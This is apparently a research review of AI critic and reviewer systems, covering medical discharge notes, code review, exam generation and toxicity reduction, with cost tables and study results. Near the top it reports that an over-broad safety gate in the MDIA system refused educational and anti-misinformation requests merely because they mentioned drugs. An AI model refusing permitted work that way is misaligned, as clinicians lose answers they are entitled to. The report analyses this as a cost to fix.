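A check that works on one kind of text can do harm on another kind that has fewer errors. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that answers clinicians' questions. Before the system writes a document such as a discharge handout, a safety gate compares the drugs with the patient's condition. For example, it looks for loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, in a patient with a fever. If the gate finds a dangerous combination, the system refuses to write the document or adds a warning.

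When the developers applied the gate to every type of task, the system's score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50 cases. It had started refusing educational requests and requests to counter misinformation because they mentioned drugs. The developers then limited the gate to text that tells someone what to take or do, and exempted requests such as talking points for a colleague who believes that vaccines cause autism.

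The true loss could be much smaller or larger because the sample has only 50 cases. The standard error of MDIA's score was about 2.3 points on the full set of 525 cases, which implies about 7.5 points on 50. The explanation is still plausible given the refusals.

Even correct flags can do harm if they concern something irrelevant. Polat and colleagues tested their critic on 52 tasks, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula. In an audit of 205 flags, 203 had no bearing on the final answer. Regenerating the flagged answers made 8% of the previously correct ones wrong, and overall accuracy went from 83% to 80%, a change within the margin of error. When the critic also checked the final calculated quantity, accuracy rose to 90%.

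A critic for discharge notes could likewise concentrate on doses, diagnoses and follow-up appointments, and leave background details alone.

### The cost of each error removed

A full account of a critic's cost has four parts:

- **Model calls:** splitting the text, finding evidence, checking claims, rewriting and checking again.
- **Delay:** the extra time before the reader gets the text. A system can check many claims at once, but it can't rewrite the text until it has the verdicts.
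- **Reviewers' time:** the minutes that people spend on each flag, whether it is genuine or false.
- **Wrongly withheld answers:** correct text that the system blocks or sends for review.

After converting all four to money, a developer can calculate:

cost per error removed = total cost / (errors before − errors after)

If the critic adds as many errors as it removes, no price is low enough.

To continue the invented example, suppose the 10,000 claims come from 500 discharge notes with 20 claims each, and the model calls cost $20 in total. A person earning $60 an hour spends two minutes on each flag, judges all of them correctly and repairs every genuine error. Leaving out delay and withheld notes, the costs are:

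| Error rate before review | False-alarm rate | Reviewer's time | Errors removed | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 24 hours | 240 | $6.13 |
| 3% | 1% | 11 hours | 240 | $2.89 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18 hours | 40 | $27.38 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 5 hours | 40 | $7.48 |

The reviewer's time accounts for most of the cost in every row, so a critic with a false-alarm rate of 1% would be worth buying even if its model calls cost five times as much. The cost per error in the second row would rise only to $3.23. Automatic rewriting avoids the reviewer's wages, but it would remove only about 120 errors instead of 240 in the first row, and it would add 22 errors in the third.

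Withheld notes can be the biggest problem. If the system holds back every note with at least one flag, a false-alarm rate of 5% per claim would block about 64% of error-free notes, because each note has 20 claims that could be wrongly flagged. At 1%, it would block about 18%. These figures assume that false alarms occur independently. If they tended to cluster in the same notes, fewer notes would be blocked. A developer who knows only the rate per claim could easily underestimate how many notes would be blocked.

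### Why OpenAI's code reviewer favours precision

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI critic that many programmers use. It reads proposed code changes, known as pull requests, and comments on possible bugs. OpenAI deliberately accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people tend to bypass a slow or noisy safety tool.

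They wanted the reviewer to make comments that maximise this expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct bug report saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A bug report is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If a correct comment about a typo saves only two minutes, it isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes five. Trębacz and colleagues likewise note that a correct stylistic comment can have negative value.

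In training, the researchers instead want automatic checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they tolerate more false alarms because no programmer has to read them. This tolerance has limits, since random verdicts in the RLAC experiments left the generator less accurate than before training.

A better critic can improve both precision and recall. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when the researchers let it read the whole codebase and run code than when they showed it only the proposed change.

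By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. On pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex model, the figure was 46%. These rates are only a rough proxy for precision, because an author may ignore a real bug or make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer. The figures also come from OpenAI, which sells the tool.

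Recall is harder to measure in use because nobody has a complete list of the bugs. The researchers instead tested the reviewer on serious bugs that people had already confirmed. It found a large share of them with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, and more computation mainly reduced false alarms. Checking code may therefore take much less computation than writing it, at least for bugs that are already known.

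Some ways of calculating precision also reward a critic for staying silent. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), another company's account of its own code reviewer, counts a pull request with no suggestions as having perfect precision. Suppose a reviewer comments on 20 of 100 pull requests, and authors adopt half of its suggestions on each. Its average precision across all 100 would be 90%, although authors rejected half its suggestions. A developer should calculate precision from the comments alone and report separately how often the critic stays silent.

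### MedAgentBrief in testing and in hospital

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) compares a single prompt with a longer process, called MedAgentBrief, for writing hospital discharge summaries. In MedAgentBrief, a model writes a draft from the patient's admission notes and latest progress note. It then goes through the other progress notes in order, adding important information and marking its source. A final pass looks for unsupported claims and removes or corrects them.

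The summaries were scored with a method called MedFactEval. For each of 30 patients, doctors chose three facts that the summary had to include. Ten language models then voted on whether each summary contained each fact. For summaries by GPT-4o, the majority vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians at a kappa of 81%, compared with 67% for a single physician.

MedAgentBrief included more of the required facts than the single prompt did with every model tested. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 48% to 65%, or about 15 more of the 90 facts. Cost and generation time also rose. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the final check, because the longer process also had the model read the notes one at a time.

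The effect on errors was less consistent. Across the systems tested, summaries contradicted between 10% and 25% of the key facts. The supplement to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* shows that the longer process reduced contradictions for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but made no difference or slightly increased them for some other models. Someone who paid for the process mainly to prevent false statements might therefore see little benefit.

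Stanford University (2026) reports that its hospital tried MedAgentBrief in the summer of 2025. The system generated summaries overnight and emailed them to physicians, so a slow process caused little inconvenience. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 physicians received 1,274 summaries for 384 discharges over ten weeks and used some of the text in 57% of discharges. The system therefore wrote about six summaries for each discharge in which a physician used any of the text.

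In feedback on 100 summaries, physicians reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two, but rated 88 as having no potential for harm if used unedited. One common omission was diagnostic uncertainty, which is lost when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Physicians gave feedback on fewer than one in ten summaries, so rare but serious errors could have gone unreported.

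More than 65% of the physicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving was 2.9 minutes and wasn't statistically significant. Burnout scores fell on average, though three of the ten physicians who answered the survey reported a higher mental workload. Developers should therefore measure reviewers' time rather than rely on reviewers' estimates, which may be far off.

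### Spending the same budget another way

A critic that improves the output may still be a poor purchase, because the same money could buy a better generator or several answers to choose from. A fair comparison would work like this:

1. Set one budget for each answer, including model calls and reviewers' time.
2. Spend it on the critic in one version of the system, on extra samples in another and on a stronger generator in a third.
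3. Tune all three on the same examples, then test them on new ones.
4. Compare the errors that remain, the correct answers lost and the delay.

Polat and colleagues provide some of the evidence for such a comparison, although their options needed different numbers of generation calls. Using their critic and rewriting each flagged answer took about 1.75 times as many calls as the model alone, while generating eight answers and picking the best took about eight times as many.

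The eight samples did better than the critic on formation energies, which measure a compound's stability, leaving 22% of the questions with a wrong or missing answer compared with 33%. The models' values were often roughly right but varied between attempts, so at least one of the eight was likely to be correct. For the formulas of rare compounds, the critic left fewer errors among the answers given, because a model that has never learned a formula is unlikely to produce it in eight attempts. If both methods used the same amount of compute, the sampling method would get about two samples instead of eight.

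The study also lets a buyer compare adding the critic with using a better generator. Qwen3-235B got 46% of its formulas wrong without the critic and 1% wrong with it, while GPT-5.5 got 1% wrong without it. Which option is cheaper depends on the prices of the two models and the database searches. The critic also raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the half-lives of radioactive isotopes, some of them very rare, from 82% to 93%, but this gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

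Evidence from medicine mostly favours simpler systems. Jang and colleagues found that hallucinations depended far more on the choice of model than on the arrangement of agents. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reports that agent systems with web browsing and other tools were modestly more accurate than the underlying models, but used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long. Hallucinations remained common even though the agent systems' built-in safeguards filtered out 89.9% of them.

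In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) found that extra steps could make answers worse. They rewrote 1,000 medical exam questions the way patients might describe their symptoms and tested 12 open models on them. In the longest process, the model sorted the patient's account into a fixed form, reasoned from the form, and then used tools such as risk calculators and a drug database. One model couldn't fill in the form reliably, so the averages that follow cover the other 11.

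This process made the models wrong on 34.2% of the cases they had got right when they answered directly from the patient's account. The tools caused only a small part of these errors, since the rate was already 27.5% with the form alone and 31.2% with the form and the reasoning step. The form kept less than three-quarters of the facts in the patients' accounts, so later steps often worked from incomplete information.

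The process also recovered 41.7% of the answers that models got right in a doctor's wording but wrong in a patient's. But overall accuracy, including on the versions in a doctor's wording, fell from 57.9% to 50.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step in a single call raised overall accuracy to 61.6%. The study tested small models and didn't use a critic, so it is better evidence against adding steps without measuring the damage they do than against critics in particular.

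Buying a better generator can also make a critic less valuable. In the invented example, the critic and reviser reduced 300 errors to 181. A better generator that made only 150 errors would beat that result without a critic. Adding the same critic would reduce the errors to about 115, so it would remove about 35 errors instead of 119 for almost the same price.

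## What tests of the two critics show about safety

A critic can remove many errors without making a system much safer, because most errors hurt nobody. The studies in this section measured substitutes for harm, such as ratings of whether a text could be dangerous, error counts, and ratings of how good the text seemed. None of them followed real readers to see whether they came to harm.

### One critic at a time

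Ge and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of critic in an ablation that ran their generator of ambulance conversations with one checker at a time. Their rule-based concept checker pairs medical terms in the ambulance report with terms in the draft that have the same spelling or similar embeddings, and flags any unmatched terms as missing or invented.

The style checker is a language model that applies an expert's rubric. For example, patients must not use specialised medical terms, and medics must ask a patient where they are instead of announcing that the patient is "oriented to place". A third checker, also rule-based, tests whether the topics come in a permitted order.

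| Checkers in use | Draft's terms found in the report | Report's terms found in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Concept checker only | 94.27% | 73.17% |
| Style checker only | 89.93% | 68.28% |
| All three | 93.70% | 73.72% |

The ablation measured factual errors and perceived quality. With the style checker alone, an LLM judge rated 90.35% of the lines as realistic, about the same as with all three checkers. The concept checker did better on facts, but only by four or five percentage points.

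That lead may be overstated, because the concept checker and the scoring program extract terms with the same tool. A draft revised until the tool finds no differences will score well even where the tool is wrong. The tool found only 62% of the terms that human annotators found, and 26% of the terms it extracted were mistakes.

The lead may also be too small, because the style checker did some fact-checking. Its prompt included the ambulance report and told it to look for invented facts and unsafe actions as well as unnatural speech. Ge and colleagues report that the three checkers together raised the two factual scores by 5.7% and 15.6% over a version with none, but they don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Depending on which they mean, the version with no checkers scored about 88% or 89% on the first measure and between 58% and 64% on the second. The style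 checker alone therefore seems to have improved both scores, which a critic that looked only at wording probably wouldn't do.

In another test, which did not use the shared tool, Ge and colleagues trained small models to predict a patient's diagnosis from the synthetic conversations, then tested them on 60 conversations between people. Of the three checkers used alone, the concept checker produced the most useful training data, possibly because it kept the medical details that a diagnosis depends on.

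*Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles more cleanly. Its system, MARA, has one reviewer for facts, one for the user's persona (a short profile of their interests) and one for coherence with the rest of the conversation. Each reviewer also rewrites the reply, and a planner decides which reviewers to use and in what order.

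In one example, a user asks when Jonas Galusha first became governor of Vermont. The draft gives 1823 instead of 1809, then asks whether the user would like the job, although the user's profile rules that out. A persona reviewer could remove the tactless question and leave the wrong year.

The table shows the average scores GPT-4o mini gave 563 replies that needed both facts and personal details. Groundedness measures whether the reply uses the relevant fact accurately.

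| Reviewers in use | Groundedness (0 to 1) | Engagingness (1 to 3) | Naturalness (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 2.15 | 2.02 |
| Facts only | 0.61 | 2.52 | 2.14 |
| Persona only | 0.49 | 2.77 | 2.18 |
| Coherence only | 0.53 | 2.57 | 1.89 |
| All three, with the planner | 0.65 | 2.83 | 2.15 |

The persona reviewer made replies much more engaging but no more accurate. Like a style critic, it fits the reply to its reader, but it isn't quite one because it compares the reply with a written profile.

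The fact reviewer had an advantage because it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other roles used the older Claude 3 Sonnet. When every role used the older model, the full system's groundedness fell from 0.65 to 0.58, so the better model accounts for nearly half of the gain. Review still helped the better model, raising groundedness from 0.58 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered alone to 0.78 when it filled every role.

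These scores measure perceived quality, and the judge agreed only moderately with people about groundedness (a rank correlation of 0.48). Eight people who rated replies to 288 of the queries confirmed the overall improvement, rating groundedness at 0.57 without review and 0.79 with the full system. They didn't rate the versions with a single reviewer.

Jeong and colleagues also tested three fixed orders of reviewers, which gives some direct evidence on which critic should go last. Groundedness was 0.60 when the fact reviewer went last and 0.56 when it went first. Engagingness was highest (2.85) when the persona reviewer went last and lowest (2.66) when the fact reviewer went last. The differences are small, but they support checking facts again after any revision for style.

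### Fewer errors, but the same safety rating

Ge and colleagues also tested for harm by having an ambulance professional read 43 conversations from each of several systems and judge whether each line spoken by a medic broke treatment protocols or could hurt the patient. The professional's annotations also measured factual accuracy without relying on the extraction tool.

| System | Medical terms found in the report | Medics' lines rated safe |
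|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 67.69% | 96.77% |
| Step-by-step prompt with an example conversation | 68.15% | 99.85% |
| NoteChat, an older system that checks only style | 80.12% | 100% |
| The full system of Ge and colleagues | 91.06% | 100% |

Step-by-step reasoning and an example conversation removed nearly all the unsafe lines but left the share of invented terms almost unchanged. The full system then had less than half NoteChat's share of invented terms, but the safety rating couldn't rise any further.

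The remaining errors may still have been harmful. The rating covered only what medics said and did, so an invented allergy mentioned by a patient wouldn't have lowered it. Nobody was treated on the basis of these conversations, which are meant to train other models. The result means that a developer can't infer a gain in safety from a gain in accuracy. In discussing the ablation, Ge and colleagues draw no conclusions about how each checker affected safety, and with ratings this close to 100% there was little room for a difference.

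The professional's ratings also cast doubt on some of the scores from LLM judges. The judges called 78% of NoteChat's lines realistic, but the professional called only 35% realistic. For the full system, both figures were about 90%. An LLM judge's scores could therefore be misleading about how much a style checker had improved a conversation.

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another medical study, turned published case reports into multiple-choice exams for testing medical AI. OpenAI's o3 wrote questions that followed each patient from the first examination to long-term care, and a second copy of o3 critiqued the questions for clinical accuracy and difficulty. The first copy revised each set until the critic judged every question accurate and more than 60% of them demanding. The system discarded any set that didn't meet this standard within ten rounds. Physicians provided the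 study's error counts.

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of producing the questions from 200 case reports:

| Method | Passed by physicians | Cost per 100 case reports |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians write the questions | 92.5% | $4,534 |
| Generator alone | 84.5% | $35 |
| Generator and critic | 93.0% | $222 |
| Generator, critic and final judge | 89.5% | $244 |

The critic reduced the failure rate from 15.5% to 7.0%, bringing the questions to about the standard of physician-written ones. The test used 200 reports, so the true gain could plausibly be from 2 to 15 percentage points. Discarding difficult sets probably explains little of this gain, because the system discarded fewer than 3% of sets when Wang and colleagues built the full exam. If the pass rate counts one set of questions per report, each additional accepted set cost about $22 in model calls.

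As the last row shows, the pass rate fell when the judge, another copy of o3, gave physicians an audit of each question with evidence from the case report. Wang and colleagues believe the audit helped physicians notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. If so, some of the questions that passed without an audit were also flawed, and the figures of 84.5% and 93.0% are both too high. The size of the critic's true effect then depends on which flaws physicians overlooked in each version.

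LiveClin is good evidence that a critic can remove errors from specialised text, but it measured faulty exam questions, not harm to patients. It also had no style critic for comparison. Its critic worked on difficulty as well as accuracy, and the share of questions that three weaker models could all answer fell from 16.5% to 5.5%.

### Critics that check everything

Commercial critics often check facts and presentation in the same pass, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two checks. For example, Microsoft's Researcher assistant has a feature called Critique, in which Claude reviews GPT's drafts. Microsoft's help page describes it as a way to improve both structure and sourcing.

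*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports the company's own test of Researcher with and without Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from fields such as medicine and law. Microsoft ran each task five times, and GPT-5.2 scored the reports against a rubric written for that task.

| What the rubric scored | Gain with Critique |
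|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | +3.33 points |
| Presentation | +3.04 points |
| Factual accuracy | +2.58 points |

All three gains were statistically significant. Citation quality also improved, though the post doesn't give a figure. Factual accuracy improved the least of the three, but this ranking could be misleading because the scores started from different levels. *Microsoft Refines Research Agent's Depth, Quality By Tapping Anthropic and OpenAI Models* (Smith, 2026) reports Microsoft's figures as proportional improvements of 32% in breadth and depth and 46% in presentation.

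If the points and percentages come from the same comparison, breadth and depth started at about 10.4 points and presentation at about 6.6, so a three-point gain was proportionally much larger for presentation. Smith gives no percentage for factual accuracy, so its proportional gain could be larger or smaller than either.

The results are an LLM judge's ratings of quality and accuracy, reported by Microsoft, which sells the product. They don't show how many harmful errors Critique removed. Microsoft didn't report separate tests of fact review and presentation review, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Since judges can mistake polish for accuracy, some of the measured gain in accuracy may have come from better presentation.

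Systems can also rank differently on accuracy than on other kinds of quality. In *DREAM* (2026), an evaluation of AI research assistants, LangChain's open-source assistant scored 57.28 for reasoning and 44.64 for factuality. Tongyi Deep Research scored 45.48 for reasoning and 55.09 for factuality, so a buyer choosing between the two on reasoning alone would have picked the less accurate one.

A critic with too many tasks may reduce accuracy. Jeong and colleagues also tested Self-Refine with feedback on ten aspects of each reply. On questions that needed both facts and personal details, the judge's score for groundedness fell from 0.49 to 0.37. People's scores fell further, from 0.57 to 0.36, and they also found the revised replies less natural.

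A single reviewer that checked facts, persona and coherence did much better, raising groundedness to 0.58. But repeating the review lowered the score to 0.50, close to its starting value. One model can evidently check both facts and style, but a developer should give it a short list of tasks and measure accuracy after every round.

### When the wording does the harm

The case that a style critic improves safety is stronger when the wording itself is harmful, as in an insult. A fact-checking critic could pass an abusive message if every claim in it is true.

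Tahmasebi, Nikzad and colleagues, in *STARDTOX*, tested a critic for toxic and biased text. It applies a standard of harm, which makes it similar to the critic in Constitutional AI, but it also checks fluency and other aspects of style. The process for reducing toxicity works like this:

1. GPT-3.5 completes a sentence.
2. Perspective API, an automatic tool for detecting abusive language, scores the completion for toxicity.
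3. A language model scores its fluency, coherence and relevance.
4. If any score misses its threshold, GPT-3.5 gets the feedback and tries again.

The researchers used 100 moderately toxic and 100 highly toxic opening phrases. The table shows the average toxicity of the completions as a percentage.

| Method | Moderately toxic openings | Highly toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 12.09 | 16.37 |
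| GPT-3.5 with an instruction to be fair | 7.44 | 14.13 |
| Two rounds of review for toxicity and quality | 5.10 | 10.29 |
| Two rounds of review for toxicity only | 4.85 | 8.68 |

Review for both toxicity and quality reduced toxicity by 58% on the moderate openings and by 37% on the highly toxic ones. The text stayed fairly coherent, with scores falling from 96% to about 91% on the moderate openings and from 97% to about 88% on the highly toxic ones. The simple instruction alone achieved two-thirds of the reduction on the moderate openings but only about a third on the highly toxic ones, so the critic was more useful where the risk was greater.

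A toxicity score is closer to a measure of harm than a fluency score is, but it is still a program's estimate of how offensive the text is. Perspective API both guided the revisions and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned to avoid words that the tool penalises. A test with human readers would show whether the revised text was less hurtful or just got a lower toxicity score.

The system's other test used BBQ, a set of passages about people from different social groups, each with a multiple-choice question. The critic checked how well the passage supported the chosen answer, which is closer to fact-checking than to style review. Some passages contain enough information to answer the question. Others are ambiguous, and for these the correct answer is usually "unknown" and the wrong answers either follow a stereotype or contradict it.

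| Passages | Accuracy before and after | Bias score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 32.70% → 17.61% | 58.07 → 16.14 |
| With enough information | 83.97% → 71.75% | 9.47 → 1.14 |

Bias and accuracy both fell sharply, although Tahmasebi and colleagues state in their abstract that the system didn't sacrifice accuracy. On the ambiguous passages, the model was wrong more often after review. It presumably replaced some stereotyped guesses with guesses about the other group, which lowers the bias score without making the answers any better supported. For example, a model might stop assuming that the younger of two people is good with computers and start assuming, also without evidence, that the older one is.

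A critic that removes offensive wording from a patient's notes could also remove medical information. If the notes describe a patient as "a drug addict", the critic could sensibly suggest "a person with opioid addiction". But if it changes the phrase to "a person with health problems", an emergency doctor loses information that could affect treatment. Developers should therefore count lost and altered claims as well as measure toxicity.

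### Tone and readability as safety measures

Readability can affect safety even when nothing in a text is offensive. A patient who misreads a correct dose may take the same wrong amount as one whose note contains the wrong dose. If e is the share of notes with a wrong dose and m is the share of correct notes that patients misread, the share of patients who act on a wrong dose is roughly:

e + (1 − e) × m

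This assumes that nobody with a wrong note takes the right dose by chance. A fact-checking critic lowers e. A style critic lowers m but can raise e if its edits change the meaning.

In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 discharge notes contain a wrong dose. A fact-checking critic and its reviser reduce this to 12. A style critic and its reviser halve the number of misreadings, but the reviser introduces a wrong dose into another 10 notes. If the system uses both critics and checks the facts last, 12 notes still contain a wrong dose and misreadings fall by half. The table shows how many patients would act on a wrong dose.

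| Review | If patients misread 10% of correct notes | If patients misread 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 40 |
| Facts only | 111 | 22 |
| Style only | 88 | 45 |
| Both, with facts checked last | 61 | 17 |

The style critic adds errors to the notes, but it still prevents more mistakes than the fact-checking critic when misreading is common. Using it alone makes patients less safe when misreading is rare. As a rough rule, simplifying the text helps if it lowers the misreading rate by more percentage points than it raises the share of notes with a wrong dose. Developers would need to measure both rates, because readability formulas and preference votes measure neither.

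A test with patients could supply the missing count of misunderstandings that could injure someone, including those caused by accurate but confusing text. A tester could randomly give each patient the original note, a version corrected for facts, a version revised for style, or a version revised for both. The patients would then explain when and how much of each drug they would take, and which symptoms would send them back to hospital. Clinicians who don't know which version a patient read would compare these answers with the hospital record and rate how serious each mistake is.

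Tone needs a similar test, since a kinder reply isn't always safer. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, models trained to be warm lost the most accuracy when users expressed sadness. People in a crisis may be more willing to read and act on a warm reply, but they may also have trouble noticing a mistake in it.

To test crisis replies, clinicians could check for dangerous advice, missed signs of immediate risk and missing emergency contacts, and readers could then say what they would do next. If readers were asked only which reply sounds more caring, a revision that changes "Call an ambulance now" to "You may want to think about calling an ambulance" could score higher than the original.
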